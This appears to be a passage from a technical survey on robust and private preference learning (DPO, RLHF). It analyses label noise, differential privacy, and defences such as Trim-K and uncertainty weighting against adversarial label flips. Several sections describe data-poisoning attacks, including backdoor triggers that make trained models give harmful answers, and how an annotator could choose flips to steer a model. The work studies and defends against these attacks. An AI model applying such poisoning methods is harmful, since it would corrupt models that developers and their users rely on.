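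For a given ε, differential privacy gives the same guarantee with 500 labels as with 5,000. But if each label has ten times the influence, the noise must be about ten times as large. The extra influence of labels under active selection thus becomes random error that affects every user of the model.

### Private labels and adversarial flips in preference learning

Randomized response also adds noise, but to the labels themselves. A device flips each annotator's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before it reaches the learner. At ε = 1, it flips 27% of the answers. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) combines this with an adversary who may inspect the dataset and change a share α of the labels. It uses an unbiased training loss that, in the log-linear model, gives the same result as robust DPO with the assumed error rate set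 to the device's flip probability.

If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, they show that the error in the fitted parameters is at most a constant times

α/(γξ) + c/(γξ√n), where c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

ignoring a term for the bound's confidence level. Here γ is the smallest value of σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and ξ measures how well the comparisons cover the least-known direction. The factor c equals 1/(1 − 2e) for a flip probability e, the same amplification that robust DPO applies to every label.

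The second term shrinks with more labels, but the first does not if the adversary controls a fixed share of them. Robust DPO therefore remains biased under adversarial flips, however large the dataset. For random flips at a known rate, the error falls as 1/√n, faster than the n^(−1/4) rate that Chowdhury and colleagues had proved for the general case.

The first term also reproduces the earlier comparison of passive and active datasets. Near ties, γ is 0.25. If one of 100 passive labels is flipped and 5% of the labels concern politeness, the term is 0.01/(0.25 × 0.05), or 0.8. With 100 evenly split labels, coverage ξ improves and the term falls to 0.08. With only ten evenly split labels, α rises to 0.1 and the term returns to 0.8. These three values are the largest influences of a single label in the respective datasets. Active selection improves ξ, but using fewer labels raises α for a fixed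 number of flips.

Zhou and colleagues' main finding is that the order of flipping and randomization matters. The first term is α/(γξ) if the adversary changes labels before the device randomizes them, and c times as large if she changes them afterwards, where c is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. They also observed the difference in experiments with GPT2-large. If the randomization runs on the annotator's own computer, a malicious annotator could bypass it and increase the first term by the factor c.

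These results assume a linear model. *SquareχPO* (2025) analyses label corruption and privacy for more general models. According to the paper, random flipping at a known rate is a weaker form of corruption than its analysis allows and is essentially equivalent to label privacy. A guarantee against random flips therefore covers something closer to privacy noise than to an attack.

### Privacy when answers determine the next question

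The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one item. Under active selection, flipping one label can change which comparisons the learner selects next, so the two datasets may differ in every later item. Using a private method only for the final training run would hide the flipped label but not its effect on the rest of the data.

One solution is to make the model private in every round and use only that private model to select queries. A label's total ε is then the sum of the ε values from every round that uses it. Suppose the learner retrains in ten rounds on all the labels collected so far, with ε = 0.1 each time. A label from the last round has a total ε of 0.1, but a label from the first round has a total of 1, and four flips among the early labels could defeat the guarantee in the earlier example. Early labels therefore get the weakest protection, although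 they have the most influence on later queries. More careful accounting methods reduce the totals somewhat, but early labels still have a higher total than later ones.

Randomized response avoids this problem because everything the learner does, including its choice of questions, depends only on the randomized answer. Each label's ε stays the same however many rounds follow. But the correction multiplies the number of labels needed by about c², which is 4.7 at ε = 1 and 400 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, an active learner that needed 500 labels would need about 200,000, far more than the passive learner's 5,000.

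A selection rule that ignores the answers, such as one based only on interval width in a linear model, also makes a single label's influence easier to calculate, because flipping that label changes no other part of the data.

### Trimming by loss

Trimming removes suspect comparisons instead of reducing their influence. Shen and Sanghavi's iterative trimmed loss method (2019) fits a model, discards the fixed share of examples with the highest loss, refits the model to the rest and repeats. Menon and colleagues mention trimming as another way to address the weakness of the Huber loss, and ROPO's filter works similarly.

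Trimming by loss removes labels that many others contradict, whether or not they are false. Suppose 95 length labels, all given honestly, split 90 to 5, and the only politeness label is false. With a penalty that adds 1 to the curvature, each of the five minority length labels has a loss of about 2.5. The false politeness label has a loss of only 0.51, because the model has partly fitted it. Trimming the five labels with the highest loss therefore removes the five minority length labels and keeps the false label, even though it has by far the most influence.

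Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) take a softer approach in *wDPO*, which they later revised as CompassDPO. They observed that under ordinary DPO, fewer than 30% of the comparisons in a batch come to supply more than half of the squared gradient length. Their two-stage method is named after winsorizing, a statistical technique that pulls extreme values in to a threshold instead of deleting them.

The first stage partly reverses labels that the model contradicts. For each comparison, it computes how much the loss would fall if the label were swapped, which under DPO is simply −m. It ignores negative values and distributes a limited budget of weight among the comparisons with the largest gains. A comparison with weight w then has the loss

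(1 − w) · ℓ(m) + w · ℓ(−m)

This is label smoothing with a separate error rate for each pair. A weight of 1 reverses the label completely. The budget caps the average weight in a batch, at 0.3 in the main CompassDPO experiments. The stage starts only after 30% of training because early margins are unreliable.

In the second stage, the method pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way down. The pull is stronger when many margins in the batch are negative or close to zero.

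Both stages compare labels within a batch, so in a batch of near ties, about 30% of the comparisons count as extreme even if all the losses are close to 0.69, and tiny differences in margin decide which ones. If the margins are exactly zero, there are no gains to rank, and the formula for distributing the budget gives every comparison the same weight. Taken literally, the formula then reduces the first stage to ordinary label smoothing with an error rate of 0.3, which leaves the relative influence of the labels unchanged. An active learner that selects near ties would produce such batches, and the method would cap them most strongly.

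Liu and colleagues' own tests show that strict limits can reduce performance. Performance was stable for average weights between 0.05 and 0.4 in the first stage but fell at higher values. It also fell when the second stage pulled losses down too strongly or used too low a threshold. The researchers attribute this to suppressing hard but informative comparisons.

### Trimming by potential impact

Yang and colleagues choose which comparisons to trim without looking at the labels. Because a flip shifts a comparison's gradient by β · v at every margin, the learner can calculate the size of the shift before training. This gives each comparison a score of

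s = β‖v‖

which is the same whichever response the annotator preferred. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains ordinary DPO on the rest. It does not try to detect false labels, so an annotator cannot escape it by making her answers look plausible.

The guarantee compares the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full, clean data. Let n be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K highest scores and s* the highest score that remains. If the attacker flips at most K labels, the difference between the two gradients is at most

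(K · s* + S)/n + K · s*/(n − K)

The first term limits the clean bias, the error that comes from discarding comparisons even when all labels are honest. The second limits the surviving attack, in which the attacker flips K of the comparisons that remain. Dividing their sum by the smallest curvature of the trimmed loss bounds the change in the fitted parameters. The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, but an unnecessarily large K discards more honest labels.

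Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but reduces the weight of the K highest-scoring ones. The comparison with rank r, counting from the highest score, gets the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K, and 1 otherwise

The weighting approaches Trim-K when τ is small and ordinary DPO when τ is large. With K = 25 and τ = 10, the highest-scoring comparison has a weight of 0.08 and the 25th a weight of 0.90, and the 25 weights sum to about 9.

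Suppose the employer has 500 comparisons, 25 with a score of 2 and the rest with a score of 0.5. Yang and colleagues' formulas then give the following limits on the gradient error for up to 25 flips.

| Method | Limit on clean bias | Limit on surviving attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Trim-K | 0.125 | 0.026 | 0.151 |
| Soft-Trim-K, τ = 10 | 0.087 | 0.041 | 0.128 |

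Trim-K cuts the attack term by almost three quarters, but its total is higher than with no defence. The total is never lower, because the limit for ordinary DPO is S/n and Trim-K adds two terms that cannot be negative. Trimming helps only if the actual clean bias is well below its limit, which happens when the discarded comparisons would have pushed the model in much the same direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods, and in their experiments Trim-K helps most when the flips fall on the highest-scoring pairs.

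Under active selection, the discarded comparisons are less likely to be redundant. At the start of learning, when the only curvature comes from a penalty that is equal in all directions, APO's score √(vᵀH⁻¹v) is proportional to the length of v. APO then ranks the candidates in the same order as Trim-K, so the first comparisons it selects for labeling are the first that Trim-K would discard. If these are the only labels in some direction, the trimmed data contain no information about that direction. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the remaining comparisons cover every direction in which training moves the model.

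Later the two rankings differ, because leverage also depends on how many labels already cover a direction. The five politeness pairs whose v has norm 0.1 have the lowest scores in that dataset, although their labels have the most influence on the parameters. Trim-K would keep these labels and delete labels on length instead.

Since the score doesn't depend on the answer, a learner that intends to trim could leave the highest-scoring pairs out of the pool before paying for labels. That would save money, but the learner would still lack the information from those pairs. A given K also removes a larger share of a small dataset. To cover one annotator who might flip all 50 of her answers, the employer must set K to 50 and discard a tenth of the 500 labels. Protecting the passive dataset of 5,000 against 50 flips would discard only 1% of its labels.

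### Whether a cap can restore the passive level of influence

There is a simple argument that no uniform cap can make active selection safe without cancelling its benefit. Training on 500 labels instead of 5,000 gives each label about ten times the influence. A cap low enough to undo this also limits the influence of honest labels, so the learner learns less from each label and needs more of them.

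The tenfold increase is in the average influence of a label, which is the relevant measure when an annotator has to answer whatever comparisons she receives. The largest influence of any one label need not rise, so an employer who worries only about the worst possible flip may have no lost robustness to restore.

Whether a cap can lower influence depends on whether the loss also includes a penalty on the parameters. Without a penalty, a tighter cap raised the influence of a flip on the close politeness question from 0.81 to as much as 5.28. With a penalty, a cap can lower influence. Suppose the penalty adds 1 to the curvature, and an active learner has 5 politeness labels while a passive one has 50. Near a tie, a flip moves the parameter by 0.44 for the active learner and 0.074 for the passive one. Capping each push at 0.037 reduces the active learner's shift to 0.074.

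This cap limits every honest label near a tie, because those labels have a gradient weight of about 0.5. If the model is already confident and right, for example with a margin of 3, honest labels have a weight of only 0.05 and false ones 0.95, so a cap of 0.1 limits only the false labels. But the model has little to learn from questions it can already answer, and under Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule, a cap, like a redescending loss, also limits the honest labels that correct confident mistakes.

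With a cap, the learner needs more labels to reach the same fit. Five unanimous labels bring the predicted preference for politeness to 76% without the cap, but only to 55% with a cap of 0.037. Reaching 76% with that cap takes 32 labels, which removes most of the saving from reducing 50 labels to 5.

The extra labels are unnecessary if the employer cares only about which response the model ranks higher. When the cap limits every label's push, the fitted parameters are proportional to the sum of the capped pushes, so halving the cap halves all the parameters and leaves every ranking unchanged. For the same reason, halving the cap does not stop a false label from reversing a ranking. In a three-to-two vote, flipping one label changes the predicted winner at any cap.

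The argument therefore holds for a uniform cap near ties. It doesn't rule out a cap that varies with leverage, which could limit the few labels with unusual influence without weakening the rest.

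## Random against adversarial flips: the same losses, a different ranking

Robust DPO can correct for random flips because they weaken the honest signal equally in every direction and otherwise partly cancel. An attacker can choose flips that all push the same way. If she flips the most important 30% of the labels, the error rate is 100% for those comparisons and zero for the others, so the 30% average is wrong for every comparison. She can also choose flips that a defence will treat as reliable.

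*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a limit on how far chosen flips can add up. In the log-linear model, K flips shift the gradient by at most

B · √(K + μK(K − 1))

where B is the largest shift that one flip can cause and μ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the feature differences of any two comparisons. If all the feature differences are perpendicular, μ is 0 and 25 flips shift the gradient by at most 5B. If some are parallel, μ is 1 and the limit is 25B. An attack that needs a larger shift is impossible. In a random sample of 401 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, μ was 0.81, which puts the limit for 25 flips at about 23B. The true limit is probably lower, because μ reflects only the most similar pair of comparisons.

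### Fewer flips for the same effect

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which comparisons to poison. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters on 42,537 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. In most of the tests, the attacker flipped labels and added a fixed trigger to the affected prompts, so that the trained model would give harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

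When the attacker used a model trained on clean data to help choose which 0.5% of the comparisons to flip (about 212), Llama 2's answers had an average rating of 3.42 after five epochs. Flipping the same number at random gave an average of 2.26. It took random flips in 4% of the dataset, eight times as many, to reach 3.43.

Human annotators cannot edit prompts, so the tests without a trigger are closer to their situation. Choosing which labels to flip gave a smaller advantage in those tests, where flipping a chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider an attack on a quarter of the labels impractical, but the comparison is still striking because randomly flipping half the labels leaves no information about preferences in them.

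Discarding the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss also missed most of the false labels, both those flipped at random and those chosen by the attacker. Filtering out the comparisons with the lowest loss instead caught about 60% of the chosen flips, so the trained model had fitted those false labels better than most honest ones. The trigger probably made them easy to fit. A loss that discounts surprising labels would have given these flips extra weight.

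The comparisons most useful for an attacker to flip differed between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An outside attacker therefore needs access to the model or a closely related one. Under active selection, an annotator needs such access less, because the learner chooses which comparisons to have labeled.

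### Three sets of flips on the same data

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of random and adversarial flips. They took 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, converted each prompt and response into 384 features with a frozen language encoder, and trained a log-linear policy on them. They then flipped 48,000 labels (30%) in three ways. Flipping this many labels is a stress test, and they do not present 30% as an estimate of how many labels attackers corrupt in practice.

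The first set of flips was random. The second, the highest-impact flips, consisted of the comparisons with the longest feature differences, which are the ones Trim-K removes. The third, the targeted flips, steered training towards a policy that departs from the reference policy by the same amount as the clean policy, but in the opposite direction. Each set was the same for every training method, so the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

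Each method's policy assigned probabilities to 100 candidate responses for each of 5,000 held-out prompts. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns on clean labels. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, so lower is better. The regularized methods add a quadratic penalty on moving away from the reference policy. WDPO and KLDPO are losses designed for cases where preferences differ between training and use.

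| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularized Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
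| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Robust DPO is best under random flips, Trim-K under highest-impact flips and WDPO under targeted flips. The random column is an average over ten sets of flips, while each adversarial column comes from a single set.

Part of the gap between the columns arises because the two responses have identical features in 35,256 of the comparisons, so flipping those labels has no effect. The features are presumably identical because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens and a long prompt left no room for the response. Random flips hit these labels as often as any others, but both attacks avoid them. The attacks therefore flip 38% of the labels that can affect the model, compared with 30% for random flips.

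### How the correction in robust DPO backfires

Robust DPO was given the true error rate of 30%, and its results under random flips matched its theory. On a scale where the reference policy is 0 and the clean fit is 1, ordinary DPO reaches roughly 0.4, because random flips leave 40% of the clean signal. Robust DPO divides the signal by 0.4 and returns to about 1, apart from noise.

Under targeted flips, the net training signal points away from the clean fit. Ordinary DPO ended 30.7 from the clean fit, farther than the reference where training started, which is about 20 away. If the parameters moved along the line from the reference (at 0) to the clean fit (at 1), they ended near −0.5. Robust DPO again divides by 0.4, which would take them to about −1.3, and lower curvature at large margins takes them further. Robust DPO and Dr. DPO ended between 54 and 58 from the clean fit. The correction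 amplifies the net signal in the labels whatever its direction, and here the attacker had determined that direction.

Flipping the highest-impact labels has a similar effect, even without a target. In the log-linear model, a comparison contributes to the fit in proportion to the length of its feature difference, so 30% of the labels can outweigh the other 70% if their feature differences are long enough. Ordinary DPO ended 25.2 from the clean fit, again further away than it started, and robust DPO nearly doubled the KL divergence.

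### Which labels Dr. DPO comes to trust

How well Dr. DPO works depends on which labels the model fits first. The first training step moves the parameters along the sum of the pushes, and comparisons with long feature differences contribute most to that sum. Each comparison's margin then changes by the product of this movement and its own feature difference, so the margins of these comparisons also change fastest. If the attacker has flipped their labels, the model soon rates the false labels as more probable, and Dr. DPO gives them more weight and gives less to the honest labels that contradict them. Targeted flips have the same effect once they control the direction of the fit. Yang and colleagues also attribute the result to the extra weight that Dr. DPO gives to easy pairs, which can be the attacked ones.

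Dr. DPO also did worse than ordinary DPO under random flips, yet in the safety experiments of Liu and colleagues it was the strongest of the existing methods at random flip rates of up to 30%. This apparent conflict may come from the measure, because Dr. DPO exaggerates majority preferences, which can help a model win match-ups while moving it away from the clean policy. Dr. DPO's figure of about zero on clean labels is harder to explain. With β′ = 1, the setting in this comparison, its loss has a different minimum from the DPO loss even without flipped labels, so the two policies should differ. Dr. DPO's other results therefore need some caution.

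### Why trimming works against one attack and fails against the other

Trim-K has little effect under random flips. About 30% of the comparisons it removes have false labels, and so do about 30% of those it keeps.

Against highest-impact flips, Trim-K removes every false label because it ranks the comparisons by the same score as the attacker and uses the same K. This makes the test the most favourable one possible for Trim-K. The remaining divergence of 0.018 equals the divergence Trim-K produces when it discards the same 48,000 comparisons from clean data.

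Trim-K removes 20,232 targeted flips and 27,768 honest comparisons, so only 42% of the comparisons it removes have false labels. This lowers the share of false labels from 30% to 25%, yet the divergence rises from 0.289 to 0.335. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of honest comparisons with high scores. Reduced curvature probably also contributes, since a comparison's push on the model is proportional to the length of its feature difference, but its curvature is proportional to the square of that length. Among the flipped comparisons, the trimmed ones accounted for 59% of the summed scores and 73% of the summed squares. If honest comparisons are similar, trimming removes a larger share of the curvature than of the push, and the remaining flips move the model further.

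The results with a penalty fit this explanation, since the penalty supplies curvature that trimming cannot remove. Regularized Trim-K reached 0.118 under targeted flips, against 0.130 for regularized DPO. As a control, Yang and colleagues trimmed the same number of comparisons at random, sparing those with identical features. With the penalty, trimming by score beat random trimming by 0.028 under highest-impact flips and by 0.009 under targeted flips. Random trimming was slightly better on clean or randomly flipped labels.

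### Penalties that keep the model near its starting point

The regularized methods seem to withstand the targeted attack mainly because they learn little from any labels. The attacker's target is 40.3 from the clean fit, and the reference is halfway between them, 20.2 from the clean fit. Regularized Trim-K finished 21.2 from the clean fit, so by this measure skipping preference training would have worked slightly better.

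The KL divergences support the same reading. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the parameter distance. Scaling the DPO and Trim-K results this way gives an estimated divergence of 0.10 to 0.13 for the untrained reference policy, a range that includes regularized Trim-K's 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO stay between 0.089 and 0.107 whatever is done to the labels, as expected of models that barely moved from the reference. On clean labels, the penalty added 0.069 to the divergence, which suggests that regularized DPO covered only about a fifth of the distance from the reference to the clean fit.

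A weaker penalty would allow more learning but give less protection. Under random flips, ordinary DPO still learned something useful and outperformed every method with a penalty. Under the targeted flips, it learned the wrong thing, so a method that learned less did better.

Yang and colleagues did not test label smoothing, which would multiply the signal by 0.4, whereas robust DPO divides it by 0.4. By the same rough scaling, label smoothing should reach about 0.08 under random flips, which is worse than DPO, and about 0.17 under targeted flips, which is better. Like the penalty, it would help under attack only by moving the model less.

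### Smaller attacks

A single annotator would rarely control 30% of the labels. Yang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks of 5% to 30% on samples of 6,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback, with three random seeds for each. They measured KL divergence over only the two responses in each held-out comparison, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. Each cell lists results for DPO, regularized DPO and regularized Trim-K, in that order.

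| Labels flipped | Stanford Human Preferences | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.023 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.040 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.030 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.043 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.072 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.032 / 0.030 |

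With 5% of labels flipped, the regularized methods are at least twice as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO. At 10%, they are about level with DPO on one dataset and worse on the other two. They clearly help only at 20% and above. In the 500-label example, the malicious annotator corrupts 5% to 10% of the labels, so on these results her employer would do as well or better with no defence. Trim-K without a penalty did not have a lower divergence than DPO at any budget on any dataset.

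A careful attacker may be able to do more damage at the smaller budgets than these attacks did. Yang and colleagues computed one attack for the 30% budget and used its first flips for the smaller budgets. At 5%, these flips cancelled only about a third of the gradient at the target. An attacker with few flips would presumably choose a nearer target. The penalty might do more good than harm against a stronger 5% attack.

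Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a small neural network with eight hidden units, run on frozen features. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO had a divergence of 0.213 and Trim-K 0.297, against 0.141 for regularized DPO and 0.115 for regularized Trim-K. The shift caused by a flip changes during training in such a network, so they also recalculated the trimming scores every 500 steps, which lowered the divergence of regularized Trim-K to 0.106. With 5% of the labels flipped, the penalty again made the results worse overall.

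### Choosing the wrong K

A developer who uses Trim-K can only guess the number of flips. Guessing too high on clean data did fairly little harm in the large experiment. With K set to 48,000 and no flips, the divergence was 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues kept a targeted attack fixed at 20% of the labels and varied the assumed K from zero to 32% of the dataset. Without a penalty, a larger K generally gave worse results. Across that range, the divergence for Trim-K rose from 0.074 to 0.089 on Stanford Human Preferences and from 0.082 to 0.110 on Anthropic's dialogues. With a penalty, the choice of K made little difference. On Stanford Human Preferences, the penalty alone lowered the divergence from 0.074 to 0.039, and also trimming 32% of the comparisons lowered it only to 0.036.

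They also chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy on held-out prompts. For Trim-K without a penalty, the best K was zero in eight of nine runs, even though a fifth of the labels were false. A K large enough for the guarantee to hold can therefore be worse in practice than no trimming. A real developer could not choose K this way, because a developer who had a clean policy would not need the defence.

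### From highest-impact flips to active selection

None of these experiments includes an active learner. Highest-impact flips are the closest substitute, because they fall on the comparisons whose labels can move the model most. An annotator cannot search the dataset for such comparisons, but some selection rules would give them to her. These flips most resemble labeling errors on APO's first queries, which can be the same comparisons that Trim-K would discard. The resemblance decreases as labels accumulate, and it is weakest for uncertainty sampling, which does not favor long feature differences.

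The experiment is harsher than active selection in one respect, because the attacker flips every label in the top 30%. Under active selection, one dishonest annotator among ten gives only a tenth of the answers, and her honest colleagues label other comparisons of the same kind. If the learner collects five labels in each direction and assigns them to annotators at random, she supplies three or more of the five in just under 1% of directions. With one label per direction, she alone decides a tenth of the directions.

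In another respect the experiment is much too mild, because its dataset is so large. With 384 features and 160,000 labels, the average leverage of a comparison is 0.0024; with 500 labels and the same features, it would be 0.77. Reversing a direction in the large dataset takes tens of thousands of coordinated flips, while in an actively chosen dataset one or two labels may determine that direction.

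Robust DPO and Dr. DPO should fail in the same way under active selection, at least in directions where false labels outweigh honest ones. In those directions, both losses strengthen the false answer, whether there are two false labels or 48,000. An annotator who always favours the same quality, such as flattery, also resembles the targeted attacker, because her flips push in a common direction. But she cannot see the whole dataset, so she cannot pick the flips that combine best.

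Trim-K's success should not carry over to active learning. Trim-K discarded 48,000 comparisons but still had 112,000 from which to learn the same preferences, and an active learner has no such surplus.

Fine-tuning a large language model could change the ranking again, because its features change during training. A model with a small KL divergence from the clean policy can also be seriously harmful, for example if it gives dangerous answers to one rare kind of request. A large divergence may only reflect different wording of equally good answers.

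## Weighting comparisons by uncertainty before the label is seen

A learner can compute a comparison's leverage before anyone labels it, so it can decide in advance how much the label will count. Uncertainty weighting multiplies the comparison's loss by a weight that falls as its leverage rises. Di and colleagues use it in robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), their algorithm for the adversary who sees each pair and its true label before deciding whether to flip the label. The weights limit how much C flips can change the estimate, even if the model rates every pair as a tie. They also slow learning most in the directions with the fewest labels, and many active learners seek out those directions.

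### The weight

In each round, the learner receives a prompt and picks two responses with feature difference v. It keeps a precision matrix

Σ = λI + γ · (sum of w · vvᵀ over the earlier comparisons)

Here λ is the strength of a quadratic penalty, I is the identity matrix, w is the weight that each earlier comparison received, and γ is the smallest value that σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) can take. Σ is therefore a cautious version of the Hessian, which credits every comparison with the least curvature it could supply. The uncertainty of the new comparison is u = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), the same form as APO's score, and its weight is

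w = min(1, α/u)

where α is a threshold that the developer sets. A comparison with an uncertainty of α or less counts fully, and one with an uncertainty of 5α counts one fifth.

RCDB's weight is a Mallows-type weight because it does not depend on the answer, but it is steeper than √(1 − h). If the first label in some direction has an uncertainty of 1 and would add as much curvature as the penalty already supplies, its leverage h is 0.5. The formula √(1 − h) gives this label a weight of 0.71, while RCDB with α = 0.2 gives it 0.2. Classical Mallows estimators compute leverage from the finished dataset, whereas RCDB uses only the comparisons collected so far. Early labels therefore keep a low weight even if the learner later collects many more comparisons in the same direction.

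Past answers affect Σ only by influencing which pairs are chosen, so an annotator cannot gain a higher weight by answering honestly for a while, though she can under RE-PO.

RCDB queries the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a multiple of u. A label with a low weight adds little precision, so the uncertainty stays high and the learner tends to query the same direction again. Starting from a precision of 1, a label that adds 1 at full weight lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.71, but only to 0.91 with α = 0.2.

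### Why each flip adds at most α

Let o be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 if she chose the second. The fitted parameters θ solve

λθ + sum of w · [σ(θ·v) − o] · v = 0

A flip changes o by 1, so it changes the sum by the vector w · v. Measure the length of a vector x by √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the precision matrix at the time of the fit. If the flip happened in round i, when the precision matrix was Σᵢ, the length of the change is

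w · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) ≤ w · √(vᵀΣᵢ⁻¹v) = w · u ≤ α

The inequality on the left holds because every later comparison adds to Σ, so the uncertainty of a given v cannot increase. The inequality on the right follows from the definition of the weight. By the triangle inequality, C flips change the sum by at most αC, whichever labels the adversary picks.

This bound carries over to the parameters because the curvature of the weighted loss is at least Σ in every direction. With high probability, the estimation error √((θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*)), where θ* is the true parameter vector, is at most

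√λ · B + αC + √(d · L/γ)

B is an upper limit on the length of θ*, d is the number of features, and L is a logarithmic factor. The three terms account for the penalty's bias, the flips and chance. If the developer sets α to √d/C, the flips contribute √d in total, about as much as chance does. The error in the predicted reward difference of any pair is at most this bound times the pair's uncertainty.

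This part of the proof does not depend on how RCDB picks its pairs, so the bound should also hold for APO, uncertainty sampling or any other rule that chooses each query from past data alone. Without weights, the same argument limits the effect of a flipped label only by the uncertainty of its comparison, which can be as high as 2/√λ.

### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Di and colleagues state their main result in terms of regret. The regret in each round is twice the reward of the best response minus the combined reward of the two displayed responses. This measure suits a chatbot whose users see both responses. A developer who pays annotators and wants only a good final model would care more about estimation error.

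Omitting γ and logarithmic factors, the regret of RCDB over T rounds is at most of the order

d√T + dC

The proof first shows that the regret in a round is at most twice the estimation error times u. With the recommended α, the error is of the order √d. The proof then adds up the uncertainties separately for comparisons with full and reduced weight. The values of w · u² add up to about d at most over the whole run, because each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. Where w is 1, the uncertainties therefore sum to at most about √(dT). Where w is α/u, each uncertainty equals w · u²/α, so they sum to at most about d/α, or √d · C. Multiplying the two sums by √d gives the terms d√T and dC.

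The weight comes from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which studies learners that choose one option at a time and observe a numerical reward. According to the paper, unweighted regression does worse because it must widen its confidence region in proportion to C, which adds regret in every round and produces a term of order C√T. An earlier algorithm, from *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021), also weights its data, but by the noise in each reward rather than by leverage. Its regret is of order dC√T. With 5 features, 2,000 rounds and 45 flips, dC is 225 and dC√T is about 10,000, or five times the number of rounds.

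No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret below order d√T + dC. The d√T term is present even when no labels are corrupted. For the dC term, Di and colleagues consider d responses, one with a reward of 1/4 and the rest with zero. Whenever the best response appears in a pair, the adversary replaces the outcome with a coin toss, up to C times. Each round compares two responses, so after Cd/4 rounds there have been Cd/2 appearances, and at least half the responses have appeared fewer than C times. If the best response is among them, the learner has no information about which one it is, and its regret has already reached order dC.

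A learner that can repeat queries from a fixed list can limit the influence of single labels without weights. Robust Phased Elimination, an algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues that is described by He and colleagues, works in phases and chooses the queries in each phase by G-optimal design. This evens out the leverage, as in the two-direction example of length and politeness. If a phase contains on the order of C² queries, no label has enough leverage for C flips to matter much. This approach doesn't work for a stream of new prompts, because the learner can't repeat the same queries.

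### The cost in labels

To see what the weights cost, take a single direction with a starting precision of 1, a threshold α of 0.2 and labels that each add 1 to the precision at full weight. At precision S the uncertainty is 1/√S, so the weight is 0.2√S until S reaches 25, and 1 from then on. The precision after each label is therefore

S + 0.2√S

This gives a precision S of 1.2 after one label, 1.42 after two and 1.66 after three. The square root of S rises by slightly less than 0.1 per label, so it takes a little over 40 labels to go from 1 to 5. The exact precision is 24.2 after 40 labels and 25.2 after 41. Without weighting, the precision reaches 25 after 24 labels.

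In a linear model, flipping a label moves the fitted parameter by the label's weight divided by the precision. The next table shows how many labels are needed to reach a given precision and the largest effect a single flip can have at that precision.

| Precision | Labels, unweighted | Labels, weighted | Largest effect, unweighted | Largest effect, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
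| 6 | 5 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 24 | 41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 99 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Weighting requires at most about 17 extra labels per direction, because later labels all count fully. For other settings, this maximum is roughly (1/α − √λ)². The proportional increase is largest when each direction has few labels. Suppose the employer's 500 actively chosen labels include 24 in each direction. Reaching the same precision with weights would take about 850 labels, still far fewer than the passive learner's 5,000. If the 500 labels instead cover 500 directions once each, it would take 2,500.

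Much of the protection in the table comes from these extra labels. With 15 labels in both cases, the largest effect of a flip is 0.08 with weights and 0.06 without, because the low weights on early labels reduce the curvature that limits the effect of a late one. In this example, weighting lowers the largest effect only up to the eighth label. It helps when a direction has very few labels because it keeps the parameter close to its starting value. A first label in a new direction moves the parameter by at most 0.17 instead of 0.50, whether the label is true or false.

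The weights may be more useful during the run than at the end. With them, a false first answer no longer makes the learner's estimate of a direction appear certain, so the learner is more likely to select that direction again. If the developer refit the model without weights after collecting the data, the early labels would regain their full influence, but the data would still include the honest answers to the repeated questions.

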